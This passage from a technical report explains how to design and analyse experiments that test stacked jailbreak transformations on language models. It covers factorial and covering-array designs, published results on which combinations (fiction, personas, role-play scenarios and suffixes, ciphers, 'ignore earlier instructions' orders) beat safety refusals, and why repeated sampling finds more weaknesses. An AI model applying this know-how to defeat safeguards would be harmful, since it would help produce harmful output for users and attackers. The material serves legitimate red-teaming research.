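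The estimates also share data, since every pair uses the same plain requests, so an error in the plain rate p₀ shifts all the predictions in the same direction. The shift is larger with three transformations, for which the additive prediction is p_A + p_B + p_C − 2p₀. If the measured plain rate is 3 points too low by chance, every such prediction will be 6 points too high. Jadhav and colleagues found that all eight of their triple combinations on GPT-4o-mini fell below the additive prediction, by 7.6 points on average. Because they all depend on the same plain rate, those eight results are weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be.

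### Factorial designs

The four cells of the worked example form the smallest full factorial design, which includes every combination of levels. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace the standard formulas to the statistician Frank Yates, who worked on agricultural experiments in the 1930s. He defined the main effect of A as the average of its effect without B and its effect with B:

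main effect of A = ½[(p_AB − p_B) + (p_A − p₀)] = ½(15 + 15) = 15 points

His interaction is half the difference between those two effects, which makes it half the percentage-point interaction used above. Anyone comparing published interactions needs to check which definition each one uses.

Every trial contributes to every estimate, which makes the design efficient. Medical researchers have often used it to answer two questions in one study. As Walwyn and colleagues describe, the ISIS-2 trial gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither, and estimated each drug's effect from all of the patients. This required assuming that the drugs did not interact. A tester looking for interactions cannot assume this, but can use the same four groups to check it.

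With three on/off transformations there are eight cells. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used all eight to separate a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and kept the request and the wording of each part fixed. Eight cells also allow the tester to isolate a true three-way interaction:

p_ABC − p_AB − p_AC − p_BC + p_A + p_B + p_C − p₀

Jadhav and colleagues use "three-way interaction" differently, to mean the difference between the combined effect of three transformations and the sum of their individual effects. That difference includes any interactions between pairs, so it can be large even when the three transformations have no interaction beyond those between pairs.

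Adding slots to a factorial design does not necessarily require more trials. Five on/off slots form 32 stacks. If the tester runs 260 requests on each stack (8,320 in total), each of the four on/off combinations of any two slots appears in eight stacks and has 2,080 trials. The tester can then estimate all ten pairwise interactions, each about as precisely as a four-cell experiment with 8,320 trials would estimate one. But each estimate averages over the settings of the other three slots, so it may differ from the interaction when those three are off.

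### Fractional designs and aliasing

A fractional factorial design runs only part of the full set of stacks, such as half or a quarter. This is reasonable if most interactions among three or more factors are small. The course notes *Fractional factorial designs* note that in a full design with five on/off factors, 16 of the 31 effects are interactions of this kind.

The price is aliasing, which means that two different effects produce exactly the same pattern in the data. Here is half of a three-slot design, with invented success rates:

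| Stack | Translation | Story | Persona | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | on | 15% |
| 2 | on | off | off | 20% |
| 3 | off | on | off | 30% |
| 4 | on | on | on | 55% |

The average with the persona is 35% and the average without it is 25%. The persona is on exactly when translation and story are both on or both off, so the 10-point difference could come from the persona or from an interaction between translation and story.

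Two explanations fit the table perfectly. In one, the plain rate is 5%, translation adds 15 points, the story 25 and the persona 10, with no interactions. In the other, the persona does nothing, the plain rate is 15%, and translation and story have a synergy of 20 points. More requests on these four stacks can't show which is right. If these were the only possibilities, adding the plain request as a fifth stack would, because it should succeed 5% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second.

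Aliasing is less severe when a larger fraction of the combinations is tested. NIST's statistics handbook gives an example of a design that would test four on/off slots in eight stacks. In this design, main effects are no longer aliased with pairwise interactions, but pairwise interactions are aliased with each other. Walwyn and colleagues also describe the ENACT experiment, which tested 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to feedback on clinical audits. Its analysis could include every main effect and pairwise interaction, but only half of the three-way interactions, because each three-way interaction was aliased with another.

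With five on/off slots, half of the 32 possible stacks are enough to estimate all main effects and pairwise interactions, if interactions among three or more slots are negligible. The tester can use the 16 stacks with an even number of transformations on, which are the plain request, all ten stacks of two and all five stacks of four. Running 520 requests on each stack takes 8,320 prompts.

The 16-test covering array for the library of twelve transformations uses the same number of prompts but cannot estimate the interactions. A model of that library has 70 unknowns: the success rate with no transformations, 12 effects of single transformations, and 57 interactions between pairs of transformations from different slots. Estimating them all requires testing at least 70 of the 432 stacks, and the array tests only 16.

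### From a failing test to its cause

A tester who only wants to know which few combinations cause failures does not need to estimate every interaction. *Coverage, Location, Detection, and Measurement*, a Fields Institute talk abstract on joint work by Colbourn and Syrotiuk, treats finding the important interactions as a separate goal between covering all interactions and measuring them all.

As test 14 of the five-slot array showed, a covering array often falls short of that goal. Seidel, Colbourn and Syrotiuk (2019), in *Robustness of Recovery in Locating Array-Based Screening Experiments*, give a smaller example with one slot of two levels and two slots of three, which could represent persona, framing and language. Nine tests cover every pair, and the seventh combines a persona, a story and mixed languages. If only that test succeeds as an attack, the cause could be the persona with mixed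 languages or the story with mixed languages, because neither pair appears in any other test.

Seidel and colleagues add three tests, one of which combines the story and mixed languages without the persona. If that pair is the cause, the attack will succeed in this test too. If the attack fails, the persona and mixed languages are the cause, assuming only one pair is responsible.

The twelve tests form a locating array, in which no two combinations appear in exactly the same set of tests, so the pattern of successes identifies the cause. A (d, t)-locating array can identify any d failing combinations of t levels each. The smallest covering arrays are especially poor at identifying causes. Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023), in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, examined the seven-test array for 15 on/off slots and found that 165 of its 420 pairs of levels appear only once.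 Each test contains about 24 of those pairs on average, and no pattern of results can distinguish between those in the same test.

A detecting array meets a stricter condition. If there are at most d failing combinations, every harmless combination must appear in at least one test that contains none of them. Crossing out every combination that appears in an unsuccessful attack then leaves only the failing ones. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) explain in *Constrained Detecting Arrays* that if there are more than d failing combinations, the remaining list may include some harmless ones but will not omit a failing one. A locating array does not guarantee this, because two failing combinations together can produce a pattern of results that points to a different cause.

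Published examples show roughly how many extra tests are needed. The fourth comes from *Scalable level-wise screening experiments using locating arrays* (Akhtar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). All the examples assume one failing pair, and the arrays may not be the smallest possible.

| Example | Levels per slot | Covering | Locating | Detecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dougherty and colleagues | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 7 | not given |
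| Seidel and colleagues | 2, 3, 3 | 9 | 12 | not given |
| Jin and colleagues | 3, 2, 3, 4 | 13 | 19 | 24 |
| Akhtar and colleagues | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 9 | 13 | not given |

For the five-slot library, a locating array needs at least 22 tests, because no test can contain more than one pair that appears nowhere else. The 64-test array from the section on test models would identify any single failing pair, because it covers every three-way combination. For example, suppose a story with an expert persona makes the model fail, but a story with a cipher does not. The array must include a test with the story, the cipher and some other persona setting. If the model resists that attack, the story and cipher pair is ruled out as the cause.

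Planning tests to locate two failing pairs at once is much harder. For 20 slots with three levels each, Dougherty and colleagues count 1,710 pairs of levels and about 1.46 million ways to choose two of them. Checking that all of these give different patterns takes more than a trillion comparisons. The five-slot library has 115 pairs and needs about 21 million comparisons, which a computer can handle easily.

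### Removing one transformation at a time

A tester can wait for an attack to succeed and then investigate why, instead of planning for every possible cause in advance. Kampel notes that such adaptive methods make weaker assumptions about the system but need access to it during testing. The basic experiment is a pair of tests that differ in one factor. If only one fails, *Causal Testing* (2018) counts this as one piece of evidence that the factor is a cause.

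Suppose again that the only successful test combines mixed languages, a cipher, an unfinished document and an expert persona. The tester can go through them in order:

1. Remove the mixed languages. If the attack still works, leave them out for good. Otherwise, put them back.
2. Do the same with the cipher, then the document, then the persona.
3. Whatever remains after these four tests is a set in which every transformation is necessary.

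This takes fewer tests than trying all six pairs, and it also works when the cause involves three or four transformations. Each removal has to be permanent because more than one pair may work. If the first two transformations are enough to break the target, and so are the last two, removing any one from the full stack changes nothing. A tester who always started again from the full stack would conclude that none of them mattered. The procedure above finds the document and the persona, but it does not show that the other pair also works.

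Removing a transformation also changes the input to every later step, and if the new prompt is unreadable, a refusal is weak evidence about the cause. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, which looks for the cause of a failure in the differences between a working and a failing scenario, allows a third result, "unresolved", alongside success and failure. Testers should mark a prompt "unresolved" when the remaining transformations are no longer present in it.

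### What noise does to these methods

All of these guarantees assume that a combination that breaks the target does so every time. If a pair works in only 30% of attempts, a single attempt will miss it 70% of the time. Nine independent attempts reduce this risk to about 4%. Running a stack on hundreds of requests mostly solves this problem, but it also gives the judge more chances to report a false success. A judge that wrongly counts 2.3% of failed attacks as successes will report about 12 successes in 520 attempts on a perfectly safe target. If one reported success were enough to count the target as broken, nearly every stack would be flagged. The tester therefore needs a threshold well above the judge's error rate, or an analysis that uses the success rates directly.

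Seidel and colleagues take the second approach. Their algorithm finds the level or pair that best explains the measured results, fits its effect, and repeats the search on the variation that remains unexplained. They also require any two candidate causes to differ in at least δ tests, a property called separation. With a separation of 3, at least one test still distinguishes the candidates even if two others give misleading results or none at all. Syrotiuk and Colbourn point out in *Requirements on Locating Arrays in Practical Experimentation* that a missing result or an outlier can otherwise leave the array unable to locate causes.

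In simulations with ten slots of three levels each, Seidel and colleagues compared a 28-test array (separation 1) with a 58-test array (separation 3). They added random noise in proportion to the range of the results. They reported that the smaller array began to fail at around 20% noise, while the larger one worked well up to 50%. The 20% threshold is rough, because the smaller array missed one of the five true factors at 20% noise, found all five at 30%, and missed one again at 40%.

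The larger array also had twice as many tests. Running the smaller one twice would also have taken 56 tests and reduced the noise, but Seidel and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separation.

The analysis misses the weakest effects first. In another simulation, with 100 slots, each effect was half the size of the one before. At 10% noise, the analysis found only five of the nine true factors, and raising the separation from 1 to 4 brought the total to six. A red team looking for one dominant combination could accept these misses. But if many transformations each weaken refusals a little, the assumption of a few strong causes is wrong, and a factorial design on fewer transformations is safer.

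Dougherty and colleagues go further and say that adaptive testing does not work when results vary from run to run. That seems too strong for language models, because a tester can repeat each removal on many requests and compare the success rates. However, a removal that lowers the rate from 45% to 30% is harder to interpret than one that stops the attack completely.

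## What experiments on combined transformations have found

Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about whether combining transformations makes an attack more effective. Bugnot and colleagues combined twelve transformations in pairs and found that few pairs worked better than the stronger transformation alone. Chowdhury and colleagues split role-play prompts into three parts and found that each part did little alone, but any two together drew a harmful answer at least half the time. The two groups tested very different kinds of combinations, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

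### Twelve transformations in 132 ordered pairs

Bugnot and colleagues ran every ordered pair of their twelve transformations on the same 520 requests and three targets. The second transformation simply rewrote whatever the first had produced, and nobody adjusted the stack to suit the target. These are the success rates of the single transformations, in percent:

| Transformation | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
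|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 63.1 | 69.9 | 46.6 |
| False premises | 16.3 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Faulty arguments | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| Claimed privileges | 12.9 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Persona | 8.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Worked examples | 7.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 |
| Unfinished text | 6.7 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
| Translation | 6.2 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| Encryption | 4.0 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| Rewording | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
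| Altered characters | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without fiction, the averages fall to 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%.

A stack counted as a successful combination only if both transformations persisted in the final prompt and the stack had a higher success rate than either transformation alone. The researchers calculated the stack's rate only from prompts in which both transformations persisted. Because some pairs had very few such prompts, they also dropped every pair with fewer than the median number for that target, which was 134 out of 520 for DeepSeek. This removed about half of the 132 pairs.

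Depending on the target, 5% to 14% of all pairs, or roughly 7 to 18, met both conditions. No pair met both on all three targets. Worked examples placed after false premises, faulty arguments or a translation succeeded on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4.

Combined attacks often failed even when both transformations persisted. When the researchers combined the order to ignore earlier instructions with altered characters, translation, encryption or rewording, both transformations persisted in an average of 338 prompts, but only 0.76% of those attacks worked. Used alone, those four transformations had an average success rate of about 5% across the three targets, so adding the order seems to have made them less effective.

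### How much of this is interference

The headline figure of 5–14% makes interference look more common than the experiment can show. Half of the pairs failed because too few of their prompts kept both effects, regardless of their success rate. Of the roughly 66 remaining pairs, between 10% and 28% outperformed both of their component transformations.

That is still a low share, since even without interaction two helpful transformations together should normally beat the better one alone. Bugnot and colleagues give no success rate for the plain requests, but they assume that the targets block nearly all of them. If so, the additive prediction is close to the sum of the two single rates, and the 48 to 59 remaining stacks that failed to beat their better transformation all fell below that prediction. For a pair such as altered characters and rewording, the shortfall is too small to matter because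 the prediction is only a few percent or less.

Some stacks that beat both of their parts may still be antagonistic. On DeepSeek, the additive prediction for false premises combined with worked examples is about 24%. A stack of the two that succeeded 20% of the time would meet the researchers' condition but still fall short of that prediction.

The condition is especially hard to meet for the 22 of 132 stacks that include fiction, because they had to exceed success rates of 69.9% on GPT-3.5 and 46.6% on GPT-4. Adding fiction after a weaker transformation often raised that transformation's success rate, but the stack did worse than fiction alone. For false premises and fiction on GPT-4, for instance, the additive prediction is about 56% and the stack stayed below 46.6%, so the antagonism was at least 10 points.

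The study's choice of baseline can mislead readers. One table marks false premises followed by fiction as a gain on all three targets, but it apparently compares the stack only with false premises used alone. The discussion also gives the reverse order, fiction followed by false premises, as an example of synergy, although stacks that began with fiction generally did worse than fiction alone.

A more serious problem is that the stacks and the single transformations were not compared on the same requests. The success rate for a single transformation covers all 520 requests, while a stack's rate covers only those on which both effects persisted. Suppose false premises succeed 20% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half, for an average of 10%. If a second transformation does nothing to the target but persists only on the easier half, the stack will score 20% and appear to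 have doubled the success rate. The bias can also lower a stack's rate, when the effects persist mainly on difficult requests. Comparing all the rates on the same subset would remove the bias.

The researchers also counted any improvement, however small, as a gain and reported no confidence intervals. With 134 prompts for the stack, 520 for the single transformation and success rates near 15%, the difference is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Some of the 7 to 18 stacks that came out ahead on each target therefore probably did so by luck. But chance can't easily explain why so many stacks did worse, because about half of the 66 remaining stacks would have come out ahead if each were exactly as good as its better part.

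Luck could also explain part of the failure to transfer. If 10% of pairs won on each target at random, the expected number winning on all three would be 132 × 0.1³, or about 0.13. Finding none is therefore likely whether the effects are specific to each target or many of the winners are noise. Rerunning the winning pairs on new requests would distinguish the two explanations.

The experiment suggests that if a tester chains automatic rewrites without checking that they are compatible, most pairs will do no better than the stronger rewrite alone. Bugnot and colleagues present this result as a lower bound on the threat, since an attacker could choose the order, repair a garbled prompt or adapt the chain to the target's answers.

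### All eight combinations of three role-play parts

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play prompts for their factorial design. They divided each prompt into a persona with its assignment, a scenario around the request, and a suffix containing the task, rules and output instructions. Because the wording never changed, every part necessarily persisted.

The targets were four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The requests came from AdvBench (257) and HarmBench (200), another public set of harmful requests. A judge sorted each response into one of three groups: a refusal, a harmful answer, or something else, such as a safe discussion or an empty reply. These are the average percentages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

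| Parts present | Harmful | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Suffix | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona, scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona, suffix | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario, suffix | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

A tester who tried the transformations one at a time would have seen gains of only 4 to 13 points, but every pair gained at least 36. Adding the third transformation to the best pair gained another 14 points, so testing pairs would have revealed most of the gain from all three.

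Across all four models, the interaction between scenario and suffix was +35.0 points without the persona (95% interval 32.9 to 37.0) and −9.2 points with it (−11.4 to −6.9). The scenario and suffix therefore reinforced each other when the persona was absent but slightly weakened each other's effect when it was present. The difference, −44.2 points, is the three-way interaction between scenario, suffix and persona.

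Testing only pairs would have missed it. For the three models in the table, the single parts and pairs predict the following rate for the full prompt if there is no three-way interaction:

50.5 + 50.9 + 65.8 − 17.7 − 19.3 − 26.4 + 13.9 = 117.7%

Because no rate can exceed 100%, the three-way interaction for these models had to be −17.7 points or lower. It was −37.5 points, so the ceiling accounts for almost half of it. Averaging over the persona would also have hidden the reversal, because the two four-model interactions average to +12.9 points, which does not describe the target's behaviour in either setting.

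The choice of scale matters for only one of the two results. Here are the predictions for scenario and suffix together, calculated from the average rates in the table:

| Setting | Measured | Additive | Independent action | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without persona | 65.8% | 31.8% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| With persona | 80.2% | 83.7% | 70.5% | 83.1% |

Without the persona, the scenario and suffix show clear synergy, with a measured rate more than 30 points above every prediction. With the persona, they show slight antagonism on two scales and a synergy of almost 10 points on the third, so whether they are antagonistic depends on the definition used.

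### What uncertain labels do to the result

The intervals are narrow because Chowdhury and colleagues had many responses, but they treat the judge's labels as correct. The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain, or 16%, and had counted 8,001 of those as harmful. To see how much could depend on such decisions, the researchers calculated the most extreme interactions that different labels could produce:

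| Scenario–suffix interaction | Saved labels | If every "other" label may change | If uncertain labels may change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without persona | +35.0 | +11.4 to +51.8 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| With persona | −9.2 | −41.8 to +12.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

With the wider bounds, either interaction could be zero or have the opposite sign. The interaction with the persona could be zero even if only the "other" labels are in doubt.

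These worst cases are unlikely. The judge would reach the lower bound of −10.2 only if it erred in one direction on stacks with both parts or neither, and in the opposite direction on stacks with exactly one. Random errors would not follow this pattern, but a judge that consistently makes the same error on one kind of prompt might come closer to the bound.

Refusals offer a partial check because counting them doesn't depend on the line between "harmful" and "other". In the three-model table, without the persona, scenario and suffix together reduce refusals by 26.9 points more than the additive prediction. With the persona, they reduce refusals by 13.8 points less than predicted. The signs are the same as before, so the pattern doesn't come only from the judge's decisions about how harmful an answer was, though the judge could still have mislabelled refusals.

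Besides the uncertainty in the labels, the results might differ for a fifth role-play prompt or a different kind of model. The intervals capture little of this uncertainty because they come from resampling requests.

### Random stacks of encodings in 2024

An earlier experiment by Huang shows that it is hard to tell how transformations interact when a study reports only the combined success of many attempts. He collected 20 text transformations that a program could reverse, including ciphers, computer encodings and changes to word order. He tested them on Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o models with 320 HarmBench requests.

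Huang first tried each of the 20 transformations alone and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. On every model, this combined rate was much higher than that of any single transformation. He then drew 25 random stacks of transformations for each request, excluding orders that made no sense, and again counted the request as broken if any stack worked. This rate was between 83.8% and 91.2%, comparable to the combined rate for the 20 single transformations. A single random stack had a low success rate.

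He concluded that a random stack may be about as effective on average as a single transformation. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the totals. If attempts were independent, 20 single transformations with a 10% success rate each would break 88% of requests, and so would 25 stacks with an 8% success rate each. The totals also depend on how much the attacks overlap, because 20 attacks that all break the same requests achieve little more than one attack does.

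The prompts also differed in where Huang applied the transformations. In the test of single transformations, he applied the same one to the request and the expected answer. In the stacks, he applied several to either the request or the answer and at most one to the other. Since he didn't compare any stack with its individual transformations, the results don't show whether their combined effect was synergistic or antagonistic. They do show that these attacks could still work with chained encodings, at least when the prompt explained each step to the target model.

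### Combinations chosen by people

Human attackers rarely choose combinations of techniques at random. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 master's students spent two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. Their nine tasks ranged from drawing out biased statements to making the model reveal a hidden word. The researchers labelled the techniques in 1,364 conversations, and the attacks succeeded in 185 of them (13.6%).

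Among the seven families of technique, success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding to 17.2% for planting misleading material earlier in the conversation. Attacks succeeded in 7 of the 110 conversations with no recognisable technique (6.4%). The most effective pair of techniques, a planted opening for the answer and a second, legitimate goal, succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%).

The pair's 30% success rate is well above 6.4%, but it is about the same as the planted opening's rate across all the combinations in which students used it. That rate was 31.1%, or 19 successes in about 61 conversations. If those include the 20 conversations with the pair, the opening succeeded in 13 of the other 41, or 32%. These results show no sign that adding the second goal raised the success rate. With only 20 conversations, the pair's true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

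More conversations would narrow that range but would not solve the main problem, which is that the students chose their own techniques. One task, getting around an arbitrary restriction in the model's instructions, had a success rate of 48%. If every other task had a success rate of 10% and techniques made no difference, a pair that students used on the easier task half the time would succeed in 29% of conversations. A single technique that they used on it a tenth of the time would succeed in about 14%. The pair would appear to double the success rate because students used it more often on the easier task.

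Skill has a similar effect if better attackers prefer certain combinations. Persistence does too, because a student who meets a refusal may add another technique, and the longer conversation then gets both labels. This could make combinations look more effective, since they come with more attempts, or less effective, since students resort to them on difficult requests. To isolate an interaction, the researchers would have to assign techniques at random within each task, or have every student try all four cells of a factorial design (neither technique, each one alone, and both together).

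The data are more useful for choosing which stacks to test. For example, most of the role-play in combined attacks involved telling the model to act as another AI. Testers could use such frequencies to weight their stacks, though the data come from students in a two-hour class, who may not resemble determined attackers.

### Why transformations reinforce each other

One explanation for synergy is that a request has to get past several defences. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) describes four: a target may look for suspicious words in the request, judge the request's purpose, look for suspicious words in its own answer, and judge whether the answer could enable harm. A transformation that defeats one defence is of little use if another still blocks the attack.

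Suppose there are two independent checks and a plain request gets past each 10% of the time. Transformation A raises the chance at the first check to 80%, and B does the same at the second:

- plain request: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%
- A alone: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%
- B alone: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%
- both: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

The prediction is 15% under additivity, about 15% under independent action, and only 43% under log-odds. Two transformations that defeat different checks can therefore show strong synergy on all three scales without affecting each other.

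Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested 13 techniques aimed at particular checks on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving partial credit for leaked information. Techniques aimed at checks for suspicious words in the request scored 13%, while those aimed at checks on the answer scored 72–79%. This suggests that defences differ in strength, but the researchers didn't test for synergy, because they didn't combine techniques aimed at different checks. Some techniques were already combinations. For example, those aimed at checks on the answer's wording changed its format and asked for milder vocabulary.

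They present the sequence of checks only as a useful abstraction, because safety training affects the whole model and doesn't create four separate filters. An earlier account they cite, by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, explains jailbreaks without filters, through two weaknesses. The goal of being helpful can conflict with safety, and safety training may not cover every form of input that the model can process. A persona could exploit the conflict while a rare language exploits the gap in training, so the two might complement each other even in a model without separate filters.

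A threshold would also produce synergy, and it can explain the reversal that Chowdhury and colleagues found. For example, a target might refuse whenever an internal warning signal is at least 5. Suppose a plain request produces a signal of 10, and the persona, scenario and suffix each reduce it by 3. With any one part the signal is 7, so the target still refuses. With any two it is 4, so the target answers, and adding the third doesn't change the outcome.

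In this example, the scenario–suffix interaction is +100 points without the persona, because neither part works alone but both together always do. With the persona, it is −100 points, because either part is enough and adding the other has no further effect. This is an extreme version of the measured change from +35.0 to −9.2, even though all three parts act on the signal in the same way. Real requests would start with different signals, so the average change would be less extreme.

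A large three-way interaction doesn't necessarily mean that failures need three transformations. In this example, every failure needs only two, so a pairwise covering array would trigger them all. A tester needs all eight combinations to predict the rates correctly, but not to discover that the target is vulnerable.

Measurements inside the models fit this explanation loosely. Chowdhury and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on harmless requests of the same form. In three models, when role-play overcame a refusal, this difference kept 75–80% of its usual strength at the request but only 9–14% where the answer begins. When the model still refused, it kept 26–30% there. The model apparently still detects that the request is harmful, but this has less influence on how it starts its answer.

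The researchers also edited this activity directly. In Llama, replacing the output of three small components with their values from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56.2 points, even though the prompt still contained the scenario. For the suffix, the most influential component they tested was in an earlier layer, and replacing its output cut harmful answers by 33.3 points. The scenario and suffix therefore seem to act partly through different components. They found no clear pathway connecting the two, and nobody has shown that refusals follow a simple threshold.

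### Why transformations interfere

The most basic kind of interference is masking, when one rewrite destroys another before the target receives the prompt. This often happened with altered characters. In the pairs Bugnot and colleagues tested, transformations that add an argument or a false premise survived much better. Prompts with false premises kept the effects of both transformations in about 420 of 520 cases on average.

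Even if both effects persist, the target may no longer interpret the request correctly. A successful attack has to avoid a refusal and also get a useful answer. Suppose a single transformation avoids a refusal 40% of the time, and the target answers usefully in 90% of those cases, for a success rate of 36%. Adding an encoding might raise the first figure to 60% but cut the second to 50%, so the stack would avoid more refusals but succeed only 30% of the time.

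Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of understanding separately by applying their 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten prompts and kept the best, so a tester who uses one fixed prompt may see larger losses.

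Much of the difference came from decoding. In the transcripts the researchers examined, a model's success at decoding correlated strongly with its accuracy (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The loss also grew with the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a jailbreak added (a rank correlation of 0.69), both among ciphers and among other jailbreaks. This is indirect evidence about stacks, because the researchers didn't add transformations to the same prompt one by one, but deeper stacks usually make prompts longer.

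This interference should therefore fade as models improve, and a result from GPT-3.5 may greatly exaggerate how often two encodings would confuse a current model. Interference could remain a problem for harder tasks, however. In the stronger models, performance generally fell more on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task by itself, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

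Greater ability can also help the target refuse, because a model that decodes a cipher easily may recognise a harmful request that a weaker model would miss. Encryption alone worked on 17.6% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 0.4% against GPT-4, although other differences between the two models may explain the gap.

Some stacks may fail because one part alerts the target to the attack. An explicit order to ignore earlier instructions almost never worked alone, and stacks containing it did badly even when their effects persisted. Bugnot and colleagues didn't test whether the order alerts the target, but replacing it with a neutral sentence of the same length would be an easy control.

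### Why the results differ

The two experiments disagree even when judged by the same criterion. In the three-model averages, every pair of role-play parts beat its better part by at least 24 points, while at most 14% of the automatic pairs beat theirs at all. On the additive scale, the role-play pairs show synergy when the third part is absent, and most of the automatic pairs that passed the persistence filter show at least slight antagonism. The choice of scale can determine the result in a close case, such as scenario and suffix with a persona present, but it can't explain a gap this large.

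The choice of material explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote complete prompts based on successful role-play attacks and then took them apart. A suffix that gives rules for a simulation makes little sense without the scenario it refers to, so it should work better when the scenario is included. Bugnot and colleagues started with twelve separate transformations and tried every pair, including many that nobody would have designed. Taking apart a stack that works will usually reveal more synergy than pairing items from a list, even if both experiments are run perfectly.

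The experiments also differed in how they ordered the transformations. A person chose the order of the role-play parts, which stayed in place around an unchanged request. The automatic rewrites ran in both orders, and each could alter all the text produced by earlier steps. The success rates for role-play therefore don't show what would happen if a model rewrote the scenario after the suffix was added, or if the suffix came first.

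The targets also differed, since one group attacked small open models and the other attacked commercial services. A defence around the model can change a stack's effect too, and one experiment found a superadditive effect against a target that checks its own answers. A fair comparison would test both kinds of stack on the same targets and requests, and would include the same requests untransformed. No published study appears to have done this.

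When a tester uses a covering array, a pair of transformations that the target has refused once may still work if the wording fits together better. Parts that depend on each other, such as a scenario and the instructions that refer to it, are better written together and tested in all combinations, while loosely related rewrites can share a pairwise array.

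## Random responses, repeated attempts and defended models

Language models usually pick each word at random from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A refusal is therefore one of many responses the model could have given. A tester who runs each stack once per request may miss weaknesses that an attacker would find by trying again.

If a stack succeeds with probability p on each draw, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in n draws is

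1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a stack of transformations succeeds 2% of the time, ten draws have only an 18% chance of including a success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 150 draws, or in general about 3 ÷ p draws for a stack that succeeds with probability p.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that repeated attempts had a large effect even without any transformation. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open model. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the strictest judge counted at least one success on half of the requests, and an informal manual review put the figure at about 42%. They used their software's default temperature, so they hadn't made the model unusually erratic.

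Some papers recommend far fewer repeats. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of them, and recommends at least three draws, or ten for decisions about deployment. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, conclude that about three draws reveal most of the observable vulnerability, but they never drew more than five responses per prompt, so they couldn't measure what a hundred would add. A few draws may be enough to tell whether a target usually refuses a prompt, but they are far too few to rule out a 2% success rate.

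### What zero successes rule out

If all n draws fail, the tester can still put an upper bound on the success rate. The 95% bound is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n for large n

| Draws, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.6% |

A single refusal is consistent with almost any attack success rate. Repeated failures put an upper bound on that rate, but only for what the tester sampled. A hundred failed attempts on one request bound the success rate for that request, whereas one failed attempt on each of 520 requests bounds the average across requests. The attack could still work half the time on one of those 520, because a single attempt would fail half the time.

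### Covering each combination several times

A covering array of index λ contains each combination in at least λ tests instead of one. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) uses λ = 5 as an example and argues that five correct results in a row give much more confidence than one. The gain depends on how often the fault appears. Five tests have a 97% chance of revealing a pair of transformations that succeeds half the time, but only a 10% chance if the pair succeeds 2% of the time.

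The simplest way to get an index of λ is to run an ordinary array λ times, but a purpose-built array can need far fewer tests. For twelve on/off slots, running the seven-test array four times takes 28 tests, while the orthogonal array contains every pair of levels four times in 16 tests. Sixteen is the minimum, because each pair of slots has four combinations and each has to appear four times.

In the five-slot library, running the 16-test array four times takes 64 tests. Running the 64-test array once also includes every pair at least four times, and it covers every three-way combination. The larger array is the better choice unless there is a reason to repeat those 16 stacks.

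The index λ counts only the stacks that contain a pair. If the tester runs every stack on R requests with m draws per request, each pair gets at least λ × R × m draws. With λ = 1, one draw per request and 520 requests, a pair that succeeds on 2% of draws would produce about ten successes. With 20 requests instead of 520, the tester would have a 33% chance of seeing at least one.

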